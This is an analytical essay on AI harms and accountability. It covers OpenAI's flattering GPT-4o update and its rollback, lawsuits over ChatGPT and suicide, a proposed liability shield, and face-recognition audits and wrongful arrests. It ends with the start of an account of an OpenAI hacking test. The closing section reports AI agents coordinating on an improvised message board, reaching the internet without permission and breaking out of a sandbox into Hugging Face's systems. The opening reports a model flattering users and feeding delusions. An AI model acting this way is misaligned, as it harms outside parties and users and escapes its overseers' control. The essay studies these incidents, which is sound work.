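OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks. Automated tests of personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good. Safety tests, which can block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, though they also covered answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. In-house experts talked to the model, a practice OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

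Some of the experts told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

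The common split between unintended harm and misuse may have contributed to this gap. Most of the safety tests that OpenAI could use to block a launch focused on people trying to do harm. OpenAI also tracked some kinds of bad behavior by the model itself, such as deception, but mostly to measure progress. An attacker would not seek out a chatbot that agrees too much, so the tests that could block a launch did not cover this flaw.

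The update had scored well on tests but made a few experts uneasy. OpenAI released it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The decision was understandable at the time, since a company that held back every update that felt slightly odd to somebody would release very little. But only the experts were in a position to notice a problem that nobody had written a test for.

### The rollback

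The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted around five days, whereas Waymo needed about six weeks to have a first fix ready for its school bus fault.

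OpenAI also changed its release process. It promised to block launches over problems of personality, reliability and deception, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the measurements look good. It began adding sycophancy tests and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. It also considered an "alpha" stage, in which volunteers would try some models early and comment on them. People who volunteer to test ChatGPT probably already like it, so this stage would help only if someone asked them about more than their satisfaction. OpenAI's two accounts mention no outside check on any of these promises.

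A rollback can undo only the changes made in the latest update. The critic in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* pointed to earlier reports that ChatGPT had reinforced people's delusions, and argued that the April update had made an existing problem much worse. If so, the rollback returned users to a version that was less flattering but still not safe for everyone.

### Why user approval is a poor signal

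OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and then looked at them again in the A/B test. A model that has learned to earn approval will probably do well on a test of approval, whatever else it has learned, so the A/B test gave OpenAI less independent evidence than it seemed to.

Another problem is that people rate an answer a few seconds after reading it. If the answer encourages them to stop talking to their friends, or to believe that a neighbor is spying on them, they may well be grateful for the support. The harm comes later, and some never recognize it as harm. The users of Critch and Russell's fictional advice bot were also content throughout its trial.

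Even if harmed users did complain, an average rating could hide their complaints. Suppose 10,000 people try the new version, 10,000 keep the old one, and about half of each group give a thumbs-up. Chance alone would typically make the groups' approval rates differ by about 0.7 percentage points. If the new version turned 15 of its 10,000 users from satisfied to furious, its approval would fall by only 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

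OpenAI later gave ChatGPT summaries to help it recognize risks that become clear only over time, such as signs of suicidal intent spread across many messages. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. The company presented this as good news because the safeguard had not made ordinary conversations worse. The result also suggests that an A/B test of user preferences would not have shown that the safeguard was missing.

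### What a trial of 10,000 people can miss

OpenAI did not say how many people took part in its A/B test. If 10,000 did and none came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 by the rule of three, which was also used for the robotaxi figures. That would be up to 150,000 of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, or 240,000 of the 800 million who used it six months later. A trial would need about three million people to lower the limit to one in a million, which would still allow for 800 cases among 800 million users. These estimates also assume that someone would find out about every serious event, which is unlikely when the company sees only the chat.

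Those figures are upper limits, and they don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The table applies those estimates to 800 million weekly users, the figure that Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) also uses.

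| Signs in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |

One person can show several signs, so the rows overlap and can't be added up. Most of these people would probably be in distress without ChatGPT, and some may get useful support from it. OpenAI also warns that small changes in method can change the numbers a lot because what it is measuring is so rare. For example, if 0.10 percent of users were planning suicide and a detector caught 90 percent of them, it would correctly flag 0.09 percent of users. If it also wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of everybody else, the total would come to 0.15 percent, and two in five of the people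 flagged would be false alarms. The estimate can also be too low, since some people at risk say nothing explicit.

Even so, the estimates help show what a small trial can miss. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, a trial of 10,000 would include about 15 of them that week. If none of the 15 suffered serious harm, the true rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 18 percent. This follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, although the shortcut itself is a little rough for so few people. The trial would give decent evidence about ordinary users but almost none about the people most at risk. OpenAI would have to test that group separately, or at least test conversations that resemble theirs.

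In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI write ideal answers and judge its models' responses. In a comparison of 630 answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, they found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. On OpenAI's automated test of such conversations, GPT-5's compliance with the company's standards rose from 77 to 91 percent, and on a similar test for emotional reliance it rose from 50 to 97 percent. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time, and OpenAI did not measure what happened to users. Still, these are large improvements within about six months of the rollback, and they suggest that iteration works much better once a company has defined the harm and started to measure it.

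Judged by the five questions, the flattery problem was close to ideal for iteration. Users and staff noticed it within days, OpenAI could replace the model for everyone at once, and bad publicity gave the company a reason to act quickly. A badly weighted reward signal doesn't adapt to engineers' corrections, and OpenAI, which had caused the problem, was also the one that had to carry out the rollback.

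Harm to suicidal users fits this pattern less well. OpenAI can change the model just as easily, but the harm seldom shows up in ratings, and some users talk their way past the safeguards. A stricter chatbot might also turn away people who only wanted someone to listen. OpenAI's incentive to act is disputed, because the families suing the company argue that the same features that made ChatGPT dangerous kept people using it.

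### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died on April 11, 2025, after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. That was about two weeks before the flattering update and less than three weeks before OpenAI announced the rollback, according to Lawdragon's profile of the family's lawyer, *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026). The update can't have contributed to his death, but the rollback doesn't address the family's complaint, because it restored an earlier version of the model their son had been using.

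Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. They argue that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people of the danger. They also allege that OpenAI had technology to block users and applied it to requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm. This allegation matters legally because a design is much harder to defend when the manufacturer was already using a safer alternative elsewhere.

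On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because its screening software had underestimated how serious the content was. That shows what OpenAI knew in August, four months after the death. The account of the flattering update is arguably more useful to the families on this point, because it describes a company that already tested its models on questions about suicide and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but had not yet made emotional reliance part of its release tests.

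OpenAI answered in November, calling the death a tragedy but denying that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that Raine had told the chatbot about years of suicidal thoughts that began before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that any harm came at least partly from his misuse of ChatGPT, in breach of terms that forbid using it for self-harm and require minors to have a parent's consent.

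The hundred referrals could help either side. They show that a safeguard existed and kept working to some extent, but they also suggest that the system detected signs of danger a hundred times and continued the conversation. A human counselor who did the same would face hard questions about why nobody stepped in.

### Foreseeable misuse

In American product liability law, misuse does not automatically clear the manufacturer. A manufacturer has to design for the ways people can be expected to use a product, including some wrong ones. For example, a chair that collapses under a standing adult may be defective even though it was sold as a seat, because people stand on chairs. In California, misuse is a complete defense only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Otherwise, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the blame. If a jury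 set a family's loss at $10 million and put 30 percent of the fault on the user, the manufacturer would pay $7 million.

OpenAI would probably struggle to show that it could not have foreseen a suicidal teenager confiding in ChatGPT. Its terms of use don't help much, since forbidding a use suggests that the company anticipated it. Causation is probably the stronger defense. Even if OpenAI knew that many suicidal people would use ChatGPT, plaintiffs would still have to prove that it caused a particular death, which is especially hard when the person had been at risk for years.

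The European Union's AI Act applies a similar idea before anyone is hurt. Providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, must assess and reduce the risks of both normal use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse." This includes misuse that may result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people confide in it. The Act also relies on fines, so a European family that wanted compensation would have to sue under its own country's product liability law. A revised EU directive extends those laws to software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and also refers to reasonably foreseeable use.

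In both systems, a user may misuse a chatbot deliberately and the developer may still be responsible if it could have foreseen the misuse. The developer's responsibility depends more on whether the use was predictable than on what the user intended, which matters mainly for dividing the blame. Writers on AI governance, by contrast, usually separate unintended harm from deliberate misuse.

### The cases in late 2026

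In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy brought Raine and 11 other California cases together as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused every case until a new judge took over, which also gave OpenAI a pause it had separately requested. The Raines had sued months before the others and presumably had the most to lose from waiting.

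According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), five of the eight cases in the original petition involve deaths, of people aged between 16 and 48. The petition blames design choices including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, heightened sycophancy and a tendency to keep the conversation going. In its account of the April update, OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

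On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states' main allegation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were not. The states can pursue that allegation without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, and it leaves less room for a misuse defense because it concerns what the company told the public. Four more people filed private suits in San Francisco the same day, and their lawyers expect those suits to join the coordinated cases. As of late 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective, as the families allege.

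One possible defense is that the Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a similar suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, and said the company had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model count as speech (Brittain, 2025). That was an early ruling, and other judges may disagree.

Several newer cases involve people who harmed someone else or planned to. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state case concerns ChatGPT's possible part in the killing, and a federal case concerns its possible part in the suicide. In April 2026 a judge let the federal case go ahead separately, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Although the same man used the same chatbot in both cases, the killing looks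 much more like deliberate misuse than the suicide does. A law that treated deliberate misuse differently from unintended harm could therefore compensate one death and not the other.

Unintended harm and deliberate misuse are even harder to separate in the lawsuit covered by Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, which alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then helped her plan to murder him. OpenAI has a clearer argument in a case about a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

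One court has used access control. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued and said it acted when it first heard of the situation, while her lawyer said it had refused to act for months. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account closed and hand over the man's chat logs. Blocking an account makes sense when the dangerous person and the target are both known, but it would have done little for Adam Raine unless somebody had first recognized how much danger he was in.

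### Dean Ball's liability shield

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks lawsuits are a bad way to deal with misuse of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes private regulators, licensed by a government commission, that AI developers could choose to join. The regulator would set safety standards and audit each developer once a year. In return, people could no longer sue the developer for harm from users' misuse of its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

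Ball mainly argues that foreseeability works as a legal test for chairs and railroads because people can misuse them in only so many ways, whereas almost any misuse of an intelligent machine is foreseeable in some sense because intelligence plays a part in everything people do. Ball imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should be liable for everything anyone does with it. American law does not hold phone companies responsible for fraud by phone, or power companies for crimes that use electricity.

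Ball also has practical objections. Lawyers tend to sue the richest company involved, which may not be the most to blame. Most cases settle or end in dismissal, so courts produce few precedents. When a case does go to trial, judges and juries without technical training end up setting the safety standards. Only about half the money awarded reaches the victims.

The comparison with a phone company fits some cases better than others. ChatGPT writes its own words instead of carrying one customer's words to another. Ball accepts that a power company should pay when a badly maintained line starts a fire, and the families' claim is closer to that because they say the product itself was faulty. The proposal would presumably let them sue on that basis, but they would first have to persuade a court that the death did not result from misuse, and OpenAI would have a strong incentive to argue that it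 did.

The shield would make that argument much more important, as the following comparison shows:

| How a court describes the use | California product liability | Ball's shield, for a certified developer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use of a defective product | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| Misuse that the developer could have foreseen | The developer pays, perhaps less the user's share of the blame | The developer pays only if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent |
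| Misuse that nobody could have foreseen | The developer does not pay | The developer does not pay |

The middle row probably covers many of the real disputes. A family whose relative misused a chatbot in a predictable way can now recover most of its loss. Under the shield, the family would get nothing from a developer that had been merely careless. Ball notes that the American program for vaccine injuries, which also replaces lawsuits, delivers about 85 percent of its damages to victims. But that program pays people who lose the right to sue, and the outline of Ball's system includes no such fund.

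The main objection to the proposal is that it could start a race to the bottom. Developers would choose their own regulator, and regulators would compete for them, partly on cost. A lenient regulator could attract the most clients, who would keep their legal protection while doing less to earn it. Ball raises this problem and answers that the government can revoke a negligent regulator's license, which immediately ends the protection of every developer it had certified. Each developer would therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lax.

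This threat works only if developers believe the government would carry it out. If three of the largest AI companies had the same regulator, revoking that regulator's license over one company's failure would expose the other two to lawsuits, even if they had behaved well. Officials would face heavy pressure to respond more mildly. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct, so a regulator that is slightly too lenient would have little to fear.

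An annual audit might not have caught the problem with the flattering update. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, so an annual audit could not have examined each one before release. An auditor could have checked whether OpenAI's process was sound, and a good one might have asked why no test covered sycophancy. A less curious auditor would have seen that OpenAI ran more kinds of tests than most companies and that all of them passed. Lawsuits are slow and come after somebody has been hurt, but they let the people who were hurt demand documents and ask questions that the company had not thought to ask.

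Ball also describes a weaker version, in which certification would create a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. A family could overturn that presumption with evidence of ordinary carelessness, such as the company overruling a warning from testers. This would keep much of the pressure that lawsuits put on developers while rewarding those that accept outside audits. Ball worries that some companies would consider the protection too weak to make joining worthwhile.

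## Audits of face recognition

Ball's private regulators would audit only developers that had chosen to join the scheme. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Timnit Gebru, of Microsoft Research, audited software from three companies that had not requested an audit, including Microsoft. The software guessed a person's sex from a photograph, and it made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with anyone else. All three companies narrowed the gap within about a year. But police and immigration officers were also increasingly using face recognition, and many objections to that use have little to do with accuracy.

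### Gender Shades

The standard photo collections for testing such software also had too few people with darker skin. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that about 80 percent of the people in one collection and 86 percent in another had lighter skin. In the first, which came from the US government, only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women. On that collection, a program that got 35 percent of those women wrong and everybody else right would have an overall error rate of about 1.5 percent, which would probably satisfy its developer.

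Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. They chose parliaments with many women. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. In the spring of 2017 they ran the portraits through services sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company also known as Megvii. They used the access open to any software developer, so they did not need the companies' cooperation. Outside evaluators working inside an AI laboratory do need it.

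| Share of people whose sex the software got wrong, 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21 percent of the collection and at least 61 percent of each company's mistakes. Poor photographs might have explained some of this, because the European portraits tended to be sharper, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, which had consistent portraits of both lighter- and darker-skinned members. They found much the same pattern there, and every mistake Microsoft's software made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman.

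### The follow-up audit

The companies received the paper, with the company names removed, in December 2017, and the results became public in February 2018. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the paper, and the other two took about six months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Named in 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Change |
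|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | −19.3 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | −30.4 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | −17.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Unknown |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Unknown |

The three named companies' overall error rates also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, so the correction did not make the results worse for other people. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the answers that its software gave with at least 99 percent confidence. Raji and Buolamwini counted all of them.

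Publicity probably worked because it gave the companies information and a reason to hurry, both of which they had lacked. A company that looked only at averages could easily miss the gap, and customers could not see it either, because none of the three companies published accuracy figures for this feature on existing test collections. The audit named three rivals at once, so a company that did nothing would have looked worse as soon as another improved. The private warning helped too. Security researchers do the same, giving the maker of a faulty program some time to repair it before they publicize the fault.

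The software was also fairly easy to fix. Microsoft and IBM both stressed the need for more varied training photographs. Customers used the software through the companies' services, so a new version could reach all of them.

Amazon and Kairos are a weak control group because nobody had measured them in 2017. They may have improved just as much from a worse starting point, and Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell. The groups also weren't comparable. Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had already responded publicly to the first audit, so Kairos had been exposed to some of the publicity. The study's design also can't separate the effect of the headlines from that of the private warning.

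Ordinary progress, without any audit, is unlikely to explain how much Microsoft and Face++ improved. Errors in face recognition, a related task, have tended to halve about every two years. At that pace, Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women would have fallen from 20.8 to about 13 percent in the 15 months between the tests, and the rates of Face++ and IBM to about 22 percent. Microsoft and Face++ did much better than this, but it is less clear whether ordinary progress explains IBM's result.

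Amazon's later results are further evidence that publicly naming a company matters. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a difference of only half a percentage point between the groups Amazon's software served best and worst, after Amazon too had faced a public audit and updated its software. The gap at Clarifai, which had not been through the same audits, was 19 points. The photographs differed from those in the earlier tests, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with the 31-point gap of 2018. But the audited companies still had large gaps on other tasks, which suggests that they had fixed little beyond what outsiders were measuring.

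### Government accuracy tests

Face recognition proper establishes who somebody is. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a cutoff. It can compare two faces, as at passport control, or search a database for a face. A false positive, which is a match between two different people, is the error behind wrongful arrests.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began publishing tests for differences between demographic groups in late 2019. Gender Shades prompted this, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 algorithms. In one-to-one comparisons, false positives were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African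 American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

Accuracy has improved greatly since then. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarizes NIST's results up to March 2026. The best algorithm for comparing two mugshots misses only one true match in 500 when the cutoff is set to allow one false positive in a million. The French-owned vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in NIST's latest mugshot searches, including one against 12 million people. It also cut its errors in searches for travelers by more than 40 percent in a year.

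In NIST's tables from March 2025, the ten most accurate algorithms still produced on average about 23 times as many false positives for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times as many for women as for men. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a leading vendor, told the Federation that the racial difference in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5. Klare has an interest in a low figure, though mislabeled photographs could have inflated NIST's. Klare also said NIST's results had helped the company find and reduce such gaps. The Federation looked at eight companies that had submitted several versions over the years. Three of them, Idemia, Toshiba and Rank One Computing, had reduced their gaps by race, sex and age, while SenseTime's had grown.

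A gap of this size matters more in a search than at passport control. Suppose a database contains *N* innocent people from the same group as the suspect, and the software wrongly matches each of them with probability *f*. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴺ. With 100,000 people and an *f* of one in 10 million, the chance is about 1 percent. If *f* is 23 times higher, it is about 21 percent. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* cautions that some search algorithms don't work as a series of separate comparisons, so NIST has to test those directly.

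All these tests use reasonably good photographs. A top algorithm misses about one person in 30 when matching pictures from an airport-style kiosk, and it can do much worse with stills from a security camera. Nobody has a large collection of such stills with known identities, so the size of the racial gap in ordinary police work is unknown.

Police may also use old software, a risk Grother lists in slides with data up to 2026. Britain's national police database was still running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software in 2025, although Cognitec had updated the product several times. Government scientists tested the old version for bias that year, with worrying results. Unlike Microsoft, which could update its online service itself, Cognitec depended on its customer to install the updates.

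### The sales limits of 2020

Some people don't want the police to identify them at all, and none of this addresses their objection. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) sets out the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use "whether it is fully accurate or not". China's government uses it to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Making such a system better at telling Uyghur faces apart would close an accuracy gap and make the surveillance more effective. Fixing the software can also intrude on people. After Gender Shades, IBM assembled a more varied set of faces from photographs on Flickr, and the people in them had not agreed to this use.

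In June 2020, during the American protests over racism and policing, three of the companies limited what they sold. IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. These were access controls, the usual remedy for misuse. Two of the three companies had already improved their software's accuracy in response to the 2018 audit.

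The limits kept those products away from police, but police could still buy face recognition from other vendors. Clearview, which searches billions of faces copied from the internet, became one of the products that American police and federal agencies use most. About a tenth of the country's police departments now use face recognition. Holding every vendor to the same limits would have required a law.

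Congress has not passed a law restricting face recognition, but some states and cities have. San Francisco and Boston banned police use, and Portland stopped private businesses from using it in public places. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant. Maryland allows police to use it only for certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defense when it was used. To settle a lawsuit in 2022, Clearview agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies. Federal regulators barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years, after employees followed, searched or threw out customers because of false matches.

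A complete ban also gives up some benefits. New York's police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. It is hard to tell from the number of arrests how many of those people were guilty, or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway, but face recognition probably helped solve some cases that would otherwise have gone unsolved.

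### Wrongful arrests

Most police rules treat a match as a lead, which officers must confirm with other evidence before they arrest anyone. In the known wrongful arrests, officers often skipped this step or did it badly. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine such wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. By June there were more than a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*.

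One of them was Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. In the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say he lives more than 300 miles away and had no connection to the restaurant. According to the lawsuit, a police officer had taken phone pictures of a screen showing the security footage, and the sheriff's office in Jacksonville ran them through its system, which reported a 93 percent match. That score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that Dillon was the man. His lawyers also allege that police never showed the child any photographs and relied on an employee who had not witnessed the encounter.

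Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software came from Idemia. Idemia's algorithms are among the best in NIST's tests for accuracy and for progress on demographic gaps. The Florida system may have been running an older version. But a 2015 training presentation for the system warned users about angled faces and uneven light, and Dillon's lawyers say the pictures of the suspect had both.

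Other departments have made similar mistakes. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a suit by a woman who spent six months in jail after North Dakota police allegedly relied on a face recognition match alone. A man from North Carolina spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children after the Jacksonville sheriff's office arrested him, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest*.

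The police officers presumably thought they had the right person, so these arrests are unintended harm by the definitions used here. But more accuracy testing would have done little for Dillon. He needed someone to stop an officer from treating a lead as proof, and in late 2026 a court moved in that direction. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after a face recognition match, although Osorio was not at the bank at the time. Osorio's lawyers say the department's own policy forbade using a match to establish identity. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the case continue in November. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and refused to give the detective immunity at this stage. If other courts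 agree, officers will have a personal reason to follow rules that many could previously ignore.

### Immigration officers and local police

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that carries out deportations, uses face recognition to identify people and check whether they are allowed to be in the country. Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* (2025), a critical commentary, describes how ICE used a system built for border crossings on American streets. Travelers at a border face the camera in good light and expect an identity check, unlike people whom agents photograph on a sidewalk.

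Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reported that ICE planned to offer an app for checking immigration status to possibly more than a thousand other agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local police already had it by June 2026. This is close to the reverse of the 2020 sales limits. Officers in a city that decided not to buy face recognition could still get it from the federal government.

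A false match here could lead to the detention or even deportation of an American citizen. Better software would make that less likely, but it would also make the app more effective for its intended purpose. Whether using it for that purpose counts as misuse depends on one's view of the policy, so it can't be determined by testing accuracy.

### Whether better accuracy and limits on use work together

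The Federation of American Scientists recommends both technical improvements and strict rules for users. This is a mostly convincing remedy for wrongful arrests, because better software flags fewer innocent people, and requiring other evidence before an arrest protects some of those it still flags.

However, the two protections overlap more than they seem to. The software tends to fail on faces that people also find difficult to tell apart. It also picks out people who look like the suspect, so a witness who then chooses the same person from a lineup adds less evidence than it appears. New York's police have some of the most detailed rules in the country, but they still arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a lineup, although he was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Detroit's rule, adopted after Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested and sued, is better in this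 respect because police need other evidence before they may put a matched person in a lineup. Phone records or a checked alibi would be more useful than a second person's judgment of the face.

Better accuracy can also make it harder to restrain the use of face recognition. If software becomes five times as accurate and police run ten times as many searches as a result, the number of false matches doubles. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021), updated in July 2026, argues that many calls for restrictions rest mainly on claims of inaccuracy and racial bias. The association is an industry group and wants fewer restrictions, but it has identified a real weakness in those calls. Campaigners who objected to the technology because it made mistakes will have a weaker case each time NIST publishes better results.

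The objection to surveillance doesn't have this weakness, and the Federation's recommendation doesn't address it, since the report excludes mass surveillance. A correct match is what harms a protester who wants to stay anonymous, so the only useful protections are limits on who may search, for what purpose and in which databases.

The five questions have quite different answers for the accuracy gap and for wrongful arrests. Outsiders could measure the accuracy gap with ordinary developer accounts, and the companies that caused it could correct it and soon had a reason to. A wrongful arrest usually comes to light only when the person arrested can prove an alibi. The vendor can't correct a detective's judgment, and police departments have faced few consequences for their mistakes so far. Nobody was adapting to defeat a fix in either case, but an audit of the vendor's software does not prevent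 an officer from misusing its output.

The Federation suggests that police departments publish how many searches they run, how many lead to an arrest and how many turn out to be wrong. Nobody knows whether a dozen known wrongful arrests came from ten thousand searches or ten million, or how many other wrongful arrests ended in a guilty plea.

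## The OpenAI test that led to an attack on Hugging Face

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face recognition software without endangering anyone, because the worst it could do during the test was mislabel a photograph. Testing how well an AI model can hack is riskier, because the model has to attack something. In July 2026, OpenAI was running such a test to learn how much its models could help a malicious hacker. The test caused harm that nobody had intended when hundreds of AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

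### Testing without the usual safeguards

The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof that it broke in. OpenAI runs tests like this to decide what protections a model needs before release. Its public products include classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous activity. A good classifier would block the hacking that the test is meant to measure, so OpenAI switched the classifiers off. It relied instead on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

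Other choices pushed the agents harder than ordinary use would. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow. Most of them ran on an internal research model, never meant for release, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks were ones none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

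A real attacker might well remove a model's safeguards, give it plenty of time and make it keep trying, so these choices made the test a better measure of misuse. They also made an accident more likely, because only the sandbox was left to stop a persistent hacking system from reaching other people's computers.

### A fix that lasted less than two days

OpenAI had several warnings. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board on an internal service, and that agents had reached the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

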